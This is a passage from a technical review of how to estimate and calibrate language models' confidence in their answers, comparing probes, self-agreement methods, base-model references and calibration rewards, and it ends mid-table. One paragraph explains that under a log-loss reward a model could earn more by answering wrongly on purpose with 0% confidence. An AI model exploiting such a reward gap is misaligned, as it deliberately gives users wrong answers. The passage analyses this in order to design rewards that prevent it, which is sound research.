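If much of the signal lies in the question, a predictor should work before the model has answered. A system could then send a hard question elsewhere without attempting it first. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027), released in July 2026, tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using questions on facts, logic and mathematics. On factual questions, a probe that read the activations before the answer had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.756 for one that read them afterward. The figures for logic were 0.628 and 0.722, and for mathematics 0.634 and 0.668.

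Kale's method narrows the gap in three steps:

1. Train a probe on gold labels to predict correctness from the activations after the answer.
2. Run this probe, the teacher, on the training answers and record the confidence it gives each one.
3. Train a second predictor, the student, to reproduce those confidences from the activations before the answer.

The student then needs only the question, so it takes less than half as much compute to run as the teacher. The teacher's outputs are also less noisy training targets than gold labels. If the model had a 60% chance of getting a question right, the gold label is still 0 or 1, whereas a good teacher's output is close to 0.6. The student's AUROC was 0.731 on factual questions, 0.696 on logic and 0.652 on mathematics.

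Kale then varied the number of training examples from 25 to 500. Averaged over the five models and three domains, the ECE was:

| Predictor | 25 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer, trained on gold labels | 0.303 | 0.225 |
| Before the answer, trained on the teacher's output | 0.265 | 0.186 |
| After the answer, trained on gold labels | 0.245 | 0.167 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 300 to 400 examples. The student trained on only 25 examples, but their labels came from a teacher trained on the full training split of graded answers. That split is 60% of 1,800 answers, or roughly 1,000 once a tenth is set aside for choosing the layer. The first two rows of the table therefore compare very different amounts of grading. Once trained, the teacher can score any number of new answers without further grading, so the size of the student's training set doesn't show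 how much grading the method needs.

These ECEs are also high. Kale chose the questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were correct. Grading 25 answers and using their accuracy as the confidence for every answer would typically be off by only about 10 points, for an ECE near 0.10, although this constant couldn't rank answers as the probes can. Kale's procedure compresses the activations to 128 numbers and fits a weight to each, with no recalibration afterward, so the probes are probably overconfident because of overfitting. Fitting a temperature on a few dozen fresh labels might remove much of that overconfidence.

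More flexible predictors were worse calibrated. With 600 training examples, the linear probe had an ECE after the answer of 0.104 on factual questions, whereas a neural network with one hidden layer had an ECE of 0.331.

### How ranking improves with labels and model size

The widest range of label counts comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes on 32 to 1,000,000 labels for 20 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. One of their six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones, such as which branch of the army someone served in. They define probe error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5, and find that it follows

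$$\text{probe error} = (1 - w)\,F + 0.5\,w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + D\sqrt{N}/B}, \qquad F = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. $F$ is the floor, the lowest error the probe can reach with unlimited labels, and $w$ is the part of the distance from guessing to that floor that still remains. For Qwen2.5, the fitted constants are $A = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.22$ and $B = 3{,}400$. Converted back to AUROC, the formula gives:

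| Model size | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 7 billion | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Larger models have a higher ceiling and get close to it with fewer labels. Getting halfway to the ceiling takes $B/\sqrt{N}$ labels, or about 4,800 for the smallest model and 400 for the largest. The curves fitted to each model separately give 8,200 and 240, so the formula is only a rough guide and understates the advantage of size. $B$ also depends on the model family. For Qwen3.5 it is 400 instead of 3,400, so a 9-billion-parameter model would get halfway with about 130 labels, compared with 1,100 for a Qwen2.5 model of that size.

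At 7 billion parameters, this curve is much steeper than the one Kapoor and colleagues found, where 1,000 labels did almost as well as 20,000. This is probably because Wu and Wei's statements come in pairs that differ only in the words that make one true and the other false. Each topic has as many true statements as false ones, so a probe gains nothing by learning which topics are hard. A model's own mistakes cluster by topic, and a probe may need few labels to learn that pattern. The experiment also measures only ranking, on statements the model didn't write, so its label counts may not apply to correctness predictors.

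Other properties are much easier to read from activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model needs to call an external tool. Across six models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. With 90 labels, they did about as well on Llama-3.1-8B (0.823) as on Llama-3.3-70B (0.826).

The best probe design also depends on how many labels are available. Wu and Wei compared a linear probe on one layer with a larger probe that reads every layer at every word. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the linear probe was better below about 9,100 labels and the larger one was better above that. Few projects that pay experts to grade answers would collect that many labels.

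### More training data doesn't steadily lower ECE

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, the small decision model from the previous section, on growing samples of labelled questions:

| Training examples | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 281 | 74.6% | 0.096 |
| 564 | 79.8% | 0.041 |
| 987 | 82.7% | 0.052 |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 0.062 |
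| 2,108 | 87.0% | 0.061 |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 0.070 |

Accuracy rose with almost every increase in data, while ECE was slightly worse with all the data than with the smallest sample. Most sizes had only one training run, and repeat runs differed by about as much as neighbouring sizes did, so the ups and downs are probably noise. In the table, twenty times as many labels brought no clear improvement in calibration. The labels give the right option for each question, and a language model wrote them, so this problem is related to grading a model's own answers but not the same.

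Training length had a larger effect. Khan and Misri trained on the 143 examples for as many updates as the full set normally gets, which took 54 passes instead of 4. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.206. With 564 examples, ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.131.

Wrong labels affected confidence before they affected accuracy. When Khan and Misri replaced 10% of the labels with random wrong options, accuracy didn't detectably change, but the model went from 6.6 points overconfident to 4.6 points underconfident. With 20% replaced, it was 12.3 points underconfident. This is roughly what one would expect if the model learned to match the faulty labels, since even perfect answers would match only 80% of them. The ECE barely reflected this shift at 10%, where it was 0.064, about the same as with clean labels.

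One way to avoid the problem is to train the predictor to rank answers and set the level of its scores separately, on labels it hasn't seen. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies this to a probe that decides when a reasoning model can stop early. It used a separate set of 1,000 examples to set the stopping threshold for a target error of 10%. The actual error stayed near 10% however many examples the probe had trained on, while more training data saved more computation, up to 47.5% with 3,000 examples.

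### Rewarding honest confidence

All the predictors so far grade answers that a model has already learned to give. Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. Usually, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution and stating a high confidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

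$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its chance $p$ of being right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it averages a reward of 0.49 by stating 70% and 0.41 by stating 99%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

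Not every reward has the second property. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 for a correct answer prevents this under the Brier score but not under log loss. With log loss, an honest model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would earn 0. Deliberate errors would earn more than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any scoring rule with a bounded penalty works if the reward for correctness is large enough, but the log loss penalty is unbounded.

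The proof describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. In the experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, or 15,000 mathematics problems. The model answered each one 32 times, and software graded every answer by comparing it with a reference, producing 640,000 grades for HotpotQA and 480,000 for mathematics. To provide plenty of errors to learn from, the researchers deleted needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions and left out mathematics problems that another model usually solved.

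| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus a second fine-tuned model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | not tested | not tested | 0.08 | 0.78 |

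RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about one point. On HotpotQA it did slightly better than a second model trained to grade the first. On mathematics it ranked answers worse than the second model until Damani and colleagues added an initial round of fine-tuning on 500 examples of how to discuss the weak points of a solution. The main experiments use one training-set size per task, so they don't show how few problems would be enough.

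Later methods change how the model expresses its confidence and how many graded answers training requires. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models trained with RLCR and similar rewards state only a handful of confidence values, which right and wrong answers share. Their method reads the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols, much like the "i" and "ii" in Kapoor and colleagues' third design, and trains it directly by squared error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents a less compute-intensive first stage, in which a model learns to state its own success rate over 50 automatically graded attempts at each question. Ten attempts per question still worked, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.18. Using fewer attempts reduces computing but not the ground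 truth required, because both versions need the same reference answers.

### No curve for frontier models

No published curve appears to show how a correctness predictor for a 2026 frontier model improves with more labels. Kapoor and colleagues' models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, Damani and colleagues' had 7 billion, and Kale's open models had at most 32 billion. Wu and Wei went up to 72 billion, but on a different task. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only by asking for their confidence. The confidence Claude stated after answering had an ECE of 0.08 on factual questions and 0.27 on logic, while GPT-5.4's had 0.19 and 0.29.

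On research problems, a frontier model's stated confidence can be much further off. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis that a model had picked for itself. The model gave itself a 62% chance of success on average and solved nine, or 10%. Its AUROC was 0.714, so it ranked the conjectures better than chance, but its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

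The nine successes are enough to roughly correct the overall level of the predicted probabilities. By the standard-error formula in the previous section, a shift fitted to them would typically get the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.4. Learning a new ranking from them is harder, and each further label requires determining whether a proof attempt on an open conjecture is sound.

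## Estimating confidence without any correctness labels

Because grading answers is expensive, some methods replace gold labels with the model's repeated answers to the same question, which take only computing time to collect. Others use the probabilities of a second model. Both approaches often improve calibration considerably, but only graded answers can show whether calibration has improved in a particular case.

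### What repeated answers measure

Self-consistency is the probability that another answer to the same question agrees with a given one. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define it as

$$s(x, a) = P(A' \equiv a \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ is the given answer, $A'$ is another answer sampled from the model, and $\equiv$ means the two answers are equivalent.

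Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia 20 times and gets Sydney 13 times, Canberra 6 times and Melbourne once. The estimated self-consistency is 0.65 for Sydney, 0.30 for Canberra and 0.05 for Melbourne. With 20 answers, the figure for Sydney is typically off by about 11 percentage points. More answers would give a more precise estimate of how often the model outputs Sydney, but Sydney would still be wrong, because the capital is Canberra.

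Self-consistency also depends on the sampling settings. A model that always chooses the most likely next word gives the same answer all 20 times, so every answer, right or wrong, has a self-consistency of 1.

Even so, self-consistency often tracks accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for base models, which have only learned to predict the next word of text. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving those answers slightly less probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made that change, provided it was easy to learn. To learn it, the model must be able to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for a short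 reply, but much less so when the answer depends on a page of reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated with any style of reply. Most models in everyday use are instruction-tuned, so the theory gives no reason to expect their self-consistency to match their accuracy.

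### BASC: two responses per question

Estimating self-consistency to within a few points takes dozens of responses per question. Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), gets by with two:

1. Sample one response to each ungraded question and compute a raw score for it, such as the average probability of its words.
2. Sample a second response to the same question, and record 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.
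3. Fit isotonic regression to these pairs of score and agreement, as if the agreements were gold labels.
4. For a new question, generate a single response, compute its score and look up the confidence on the fitted curve.

One agreement says little about one question. In the Australian example, a second response would match "Sydney" with probability 0.65, but the recorded value can only be 0 or 1. Its average is correct, though, and isotonic regression only needs averages over questions with similar scores. If 100 responses have a raw score near 0.9 and the second answer agrees in 70 cases, the curve will map 0.9 to about 0.7. In symbols, with $B$ for the recorded agreement, $S$ for the true self-consistency and $U$ for the raw score,

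$$E[B \mid U] = E[S \mid U].$$

This version can't improve on the raw score's ranking. A second version learns a new score by training a logistic regression on half the questions to predict agreement from the model's activations at the last word. It uses the other half for the isotonic fit.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems. Six also answered three sets of factual questions, while the other three didn't follow the required answer format reliably enough. That makes 36 combinations of model and task. Each task had 1,000 questions, 400 for calibration and 600 for testing. The table gives averages over these combinations.

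| Method | Gold labels | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.102 | 0.293 |
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 0.401 |
| BASC on word probabilities | 0 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.037 | 0.144 |
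| Learned score, trained on gold labels | 400 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

BASC cut the ECE of word probabilities by about two-thirds without using any graded answers. Replacing the agreements with 400 gold labels would have lowered ECE only from about 0.046 to 0.038 on mathematics. The same replacement would have helped much more on factual questions, lowering the learned score's ECE from 0.119 to 0.064.

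Generating 100 further answers to each test question gave the best ranking, with an AUROC well above that of the predictor trained on gold labels, but doing this for every question takes too much compute for most uses. The learned score recovered only a small part of this advantage. Using five responses per training question instead of two raised its AUROC from 0.685 to 0.708 and left ECE about the same.

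BASC can also be used on closed models. When Zollo and colleagues computed the learned score from the activations of a small open model that read the question and response, the results were nearly identical to those from the answering model's own activations.

Spreading responses over many questions worked better than measuring each question carefully. With 800 total responses, the learned score had a lower ECE than two alternatives had with 8,000. Both alternatives estimated self-consistency question by question. One took its training targets from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025), which teaches a model to predict, in a single pass, a score based on its self-consistency. Part of the difference comes from the separate isotonic step, since BASC's ECE roughly doubled without it.

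### What more ungraded questions can't fix

BASC learns to predict self-consistency, and what a user wants is the chance of being right. Zollo and colleagues separate the two sources of error with an inequality. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, and let $Z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\bigl|E[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \;\le\; \underbrace{\bigl|E[S \mid C] - C\bigr|}_{\text{error in predicting self-consistency}} + \underbrace{\bigl|E[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|}_{\text{gap between self-consistency and correctness}}.$$

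The left side is the calibration gap at confidence $C$. Adding ungraded questions shrinks only the first term on the right. Zollo and colleagues prove that the average of this term goes to zero as the number of questions $n$ grows, even if the raw score is useless for ranking. Their bound shrinks slowly, at roughly $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. They note that the bound isn't tight at the sizes they tested.

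Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a particular question. Any second response agrees with the first, so self-consistency is 1 and a perfect predictor of self-consistency reports 100% confidence. The first term is 0 and the second is 1. In practice, such questions are mixed in with easy ones. Suppose a score picks out 1,000 questions on which a model always repeats itself, and 800 of the repeated answers are right. BASC will assign 100% confidence to all of them, even with data from a million more questions like them. Grading 50 of the answers would reveal about ten errors, which is enough to show that 100% is far too high.

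In the table, agreement with 100 further answers has an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions. Nearly all of that error comes from the second term, because agreement with 100 answers measures self-consistency almost exactly.

BASC had a lower ECE on factual questions than the 100 answers did, probably because its confidence is coarser and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as they did for Model A. The 100 answers had the better Brier score, 0.125 against 0.162 for BASC.

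Repeated errors also don't seem to go away as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 15 responses to each question a model had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 agreed with the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more often self-consistent, and repeated sampling can't reveal those.

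Tan and colleagues also tested how well existing methods detect these errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers are spread over different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors are almost true by definition, because answers that never vary have no spread. Probes trained on gold labels also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Their AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors. Gold labels therefore help with self-consistent errors, but probes can't fully distinguish them from correct answers using the answering model's activations.

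### Using a base model as the reference

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. A second model can therefore provide information that asking the first model again can't.

The second family of label-free methods takes its confidence levels from a reference model, usually the base model before it was post-trained into an assistant. Post-training tends to make models more accurate but overconfident, so the base model may be better calibrated even if it is less accurate. However, because both models were trained on the same text, the base model probably shares more of the assistant's mistakes than an unrelated model would.

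*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions. Simply choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities closest to the base model's makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with 95% confidence, while the base model gives "yes" only 40%. No temperature can bring 95% below 50%, so the best fit on this question is an infinite temperature, which gives exactly 50%. Enough questions like this will push the overall temperature far too high.

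Another problem is that the 40% is the base model's confidence in its own answer. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how often the better model is right when the two differ. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer, a method they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). On MMLU, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 from a temperature fitted to gold labels. But those labels came from each subject's small validation set, so that temperature was a weak baseline.

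The reference model can come from a different company. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070. Two other base models gave 0.078 and 0.080. One weakness is that DACA also applies the temperature to questions on which the models disagree. These are probably harder, and the method doesn't check that the temperature suits them.

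*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence in a free-text answer by having the base model read the post-trained model's answer and averaging the probabilities that the base model gives to each word. Running a second model takes more compute, so the paper also offers a lighter version. This version learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations to those of the base model, and then needs only the base model's output layer. Training the map requires questions but no gold labels.

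The full version had an ECE 43% lower on average than the best earlier label-free methods, and the cheaper one 35% lower. Averages over the three models tested, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, show how much this depends on the questions:

| Dataset | Raw word probabilities | BaseCal, no gold labels | Temperature fitted to gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.084 |
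| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.082 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.143 |

BaseCal calibrated the model nearly as well as gold labels did on TriviaQA, and better than they did on MMLU. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, it roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining error was about three times what it was with a single parameter fitted to gold labels. Someone without graded answers couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

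### Finding contradictions between two models

Neither DACA nor BaseCal guarantees an improvement. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when a reference predictor can guarantee one. In their example, two predictors forecast whether an investment will double in value. The main predictor gives a probability of 10% in half the cases (group A) and 70% in the other half (group B). The reference always gives 50% and is known to be perfectly calibrated.

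If the main predictor were calibrated, investments would double in 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40% of cases. If the reference is calibrated, they double in 50% of cases, so we can conclude that the main predictor is miscalibrated without observing any outcomes.

The correction is the smallest change that removes the contradiction. For the Brier score, it replaces 10% and 70% with 20% and 80%, the closest pair in squared distance that averages 50%. This lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. If both are 50%, it falls from 0.35 to 0.34.

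The guarantee covers the Brier score and other proper losses, but not ECE. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, the main predictor is off by 40 points in one group and 20 in the other before the correction, and by 30 in each after it, so its ECE is 0.30 both times. A reference that always predicts 50% can correct the overall level, but it has no information about how the two groups differ.

Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of their outputs and the true outcome matches the observed pairs of outputs and makes both predictors calibrated. They prove that a correction with a guaranteed improvement exists if and only if the predictors are not mutually calibrated.

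Agreement between the two therefore proves little. If the reference had always predicted 40%, the two would not have contradicted each other. The true rate could still have been 40% in both groups, with the main predictor off by 30 points in each.

Kong and colleagues used base models as references for the post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B on multiple-choice questions. ECE fell by 47% to 87% in the six main comparisons. Ministral had the largest reduction, from 0.166 to 0.022 on a revised version of MMLU. LLaMA had the smallest, from 0.253 to 0.134 on the same questions, which was well above DACA's 0.045. Kong and colleagues attribute LLaMA's weaker result to its base model, which gave low confidence to unusually many answers and so was a poorer reference.

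### How wrong the reference can be

An obvious objection is that all this assumes a calibrated reference, and finding out whether a reference is calibrated normally takes gold labels. Kong and colleagues respond by relaxing the assumption. If $\epsilon$ is the reference's average calibration error, summed over the possible outcomes, then

$$\text{reduction in loss} \;\ge\; A - B\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

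The correction still helps if $A > B\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $A$ is the improvement that a perfect reference would guarantee and $B$ measures how far the correction moves the predictions. Both $A$ and $B$ come from ungraded data.

In the investment example, suppose the reference is 50% but investments really double in 45% of cases. Moving the predictions from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80% then does not change the Brier score. If the true figure is 40%, the correction makes the score worse by 0.01. The correction therefore helps as long as the reference is less than 5 percentage points too high. The general bound is much stricter and guarantees an improvement only if the reference is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the true figure.

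The relaxation only partly addresses the objection, because $\epsilon$ is unknown without gold labels. Kong and colleagues suggest relying on prior knowledge of the model family, or grading a small sample to see which model is better calibrated. (The later section on checking calibration covers how many labels that comparison needs.) So their method can fit the correction without gold labels but may need some to choose the reference.

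An imperfect reference can still be useful. On CommonsenseQA, the Ministral base model had an ECE of 0.135, not much better than the post-trained model's 0.169, yet the corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.057.

### Base models are poor references for reasoning models

The base model, the usual choice of reference, works much less well for models that reason at length. Zollo and colleagues had the base versions of five Qwen3 models score the reasoning models' responses, much as BaseCal does. They measured calibration by the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over five tasks. The gap was 0.22 to 0.33 for the base models' confidence, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for agreement with 100 further answers. It rose to 0.41 to 0.66 when they left out the reasoning and had the base models score only the final answer.

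The base models also ranked the full responses poorly. Their confidence had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.43, so responses with higher confidence were more often wrong. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the base models' training text. Their test doesn't cover every method in this family, since DACA uses the base model differently and Kong and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions. But both methods still need a calibrated reference.

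Long reasoning may not be the whole explanation. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested BaseCal on Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched off. BaseCal had an ECE of 0.096 on MATH500, where the model got 84% of the problems right, and 0.633 on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, where the model got 22% right. A base model's word probabilities may reflect how normal a solution looks, and a wrong solution to a hard problem can look normal.

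### Training a model on its own agreement

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Test-Time Calibration Learning (TTCL), released in October 2026, changes the model instead of adding a correction afterward. The model answers each ungraded question 32 times and states its confidence each time. It gets one reward for giving the most common answer. The second reward, $-(c - f)^2$, is the Brier penalty from RLCR with agreement in place of correctness. Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $f$ is the share of the 32 answers that match the one being scored.

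Training on agreement can make agreement a less reliable signal. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, which raises the confidence target for the next round even if the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model can end up giving the same wrong answer every time with nearly 100% confidence. To slow this feedback, they take the targets from a stored record of the original model's answers and move that record only 1% of the way toward the new answers after each pass through the questions.

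TTCL's calibration objective provably differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the average gap between an answer's frequency and its true chance of being right. This gap is closely related to the second term in BASC's inequality, and no amount of ungraded data makes either one small.

Using an answer's frequency as the target, as TTCL does, worked far better than treating the most common answer as the truth. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-4B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.155 with TTCL and 0.836 when Zhang and colleagues treated the most common answer as the truth. TTCL also reduced the model's ECE on two mathematics benchmarks, from 0.155 to 0.029 on MATH500 and from 0.807 to 0.261 on AIME 2025.

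Agreement still left large calibration errors on factual questions. On HotpotQA, TTCL raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.82 and lowered its ECE from 0.831 to 0.367. The model was right only 10% of the time, so an ECE of 0.367 means it was still badly overconfident. Grading 50 answers and using their accuracy as the confidence for every answer would typically be off by only about 4 percentage points, but it wouldn't rank the answers as TTCL does.

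## Training on the model's self-agreement first, then on a few gold labels

Ni and colleagues train a model first on agreement among its own answers, then on gold labels. They hypothesize that agreement can teach the model to express a confidence, so that gold labels are needed only to match that confidence to the model's accuracy. If so, far fewer gold labels should be enough.

Ni and colleagues released EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration) in October 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 accepted a version titled *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*. Its main result is that EliCal with 1,000 labelled questions does almost as well as ordinary training with about 560,000. The saving looks real on factual questions, but it depends on the model and the kind of question, and the experiment used far more ground truth than 1,000 verdicts.

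### How EliCal works

EliCal trains a correctness predictor that reads only the question, so its confidence is available before the model answers. The model's own weights stay fixed. Ni and colleagues add small LoRA matrices to every linear layer, and a new output that turns the last layer's activations at the end of the question, $h$, into a single number:

$$\hat{c} = w^\top h + b$$

Training adjusts the LoRA matrices, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ in two stages:

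1. For each of 567,647 questions, the model gives one main answer, by always choosing the most likely next word, and 20 sampled answers. The training target is the share of the 20 that agree with the main answer. This stage needs no reference answers.
2. For a much smaller set of questions with reference answers, the target is the share of the model's responses that are correct. Training continues from where the first stage ended.

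Both stages minimise the squared difference between $\hat{c}$ and the target. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the first stage trains the predictor toward 0.65, the share of samples that gave the main answer, Sydney. The second stage trains it toward 0.30, the share that gave the correct answer, Canberra.

Ni and colleagues test confidence against whether the main answer is right, which is not quite the same as the second target. A main answer of Sydney is wrong no matter how many of the samples are Canberra. Over many questions, the two measures are probably close enough that the difference matters little.

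A model can't compute whether its own answers are correct, even when they agree, so a second stage has to supply that information from outside. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models for self-consistency, treats calibration as a special case for the same reason.

To train and test the method, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench from ten public collections of factual questions. Five of them supply the training questions and 37,904 test questions:

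- Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which mostly ask for a single fact;
- HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), which require combining several facts;
- ParaRel, whose questions come from templates.

The other five (SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA) supply 32,805 questions for testing how well a predictor works on new datasets. For three models, HonestyBench includes the main answer and 20 samples for every question, along with how many samples agree and how many are correct.

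### What 1,000 labelled questions achieved

The natural comparison is label-only training, which uses the same predictor and gold labels but skips the first stage. The table gives the average AUROC on test questions from the five training datasets, weighted by the number of questions in each dataset.

| Model | Agreement of 20 samples | Label-only, 1,000 labels | EliCal, 1,000 labels | Label-only, all labels |
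|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.833 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.870 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.795 | 0.833 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, training on 1,000 labels alone gave about as good a ranking as training on agreement alone, and using both, as EliCal does, gave a much better one. EliCal was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05 compared with 0.15 for label-only training on the same labels. With all the labels, the two methods scored nearly the same, 0.865 for EliCal and 0.862 for label-only training.

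The advantage held on the five new datasets, where Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC was 0.845 with EliCal, 0.773 with 1,000 labels alone and 0.858 with all the labels alone. These datasets are fairly similar to the training data, since they also consist of free-form factual questions, most of them based on Wikipedia.

MMLU is a harder test of transfer because the question format also changes, from free-form to multiple choice. Label-only training remained behind EliCal there even with all 560,000 gold labels. So the self-agreement stage improved transfer to MMLU beyond what the gold labels achieved alone.

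EliCal still beats label-only training with 1,000 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model, and Ni and colleagues take the results there as evidence that the method scales well with model size. But its lead shrinks from 0.110 at 7 billion parameters to 0.088 at 14 billion and 0.051 at 32 billion. EliCal's score hardly changes, while label-only training scores higher on the largest model. That fits Wu and Wei's finding that probes on larger models need fewer labels. Three sizes from one model family don't establish a trend, but they give some reason to expect EliCal to save fewer labels on even larger models.

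The first stage can be much cheaper than the main experiment suggests. Ni and colleagues repeated it with 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples per question:

| Samples per question | Agreement itself | First stage alone | EliCal, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
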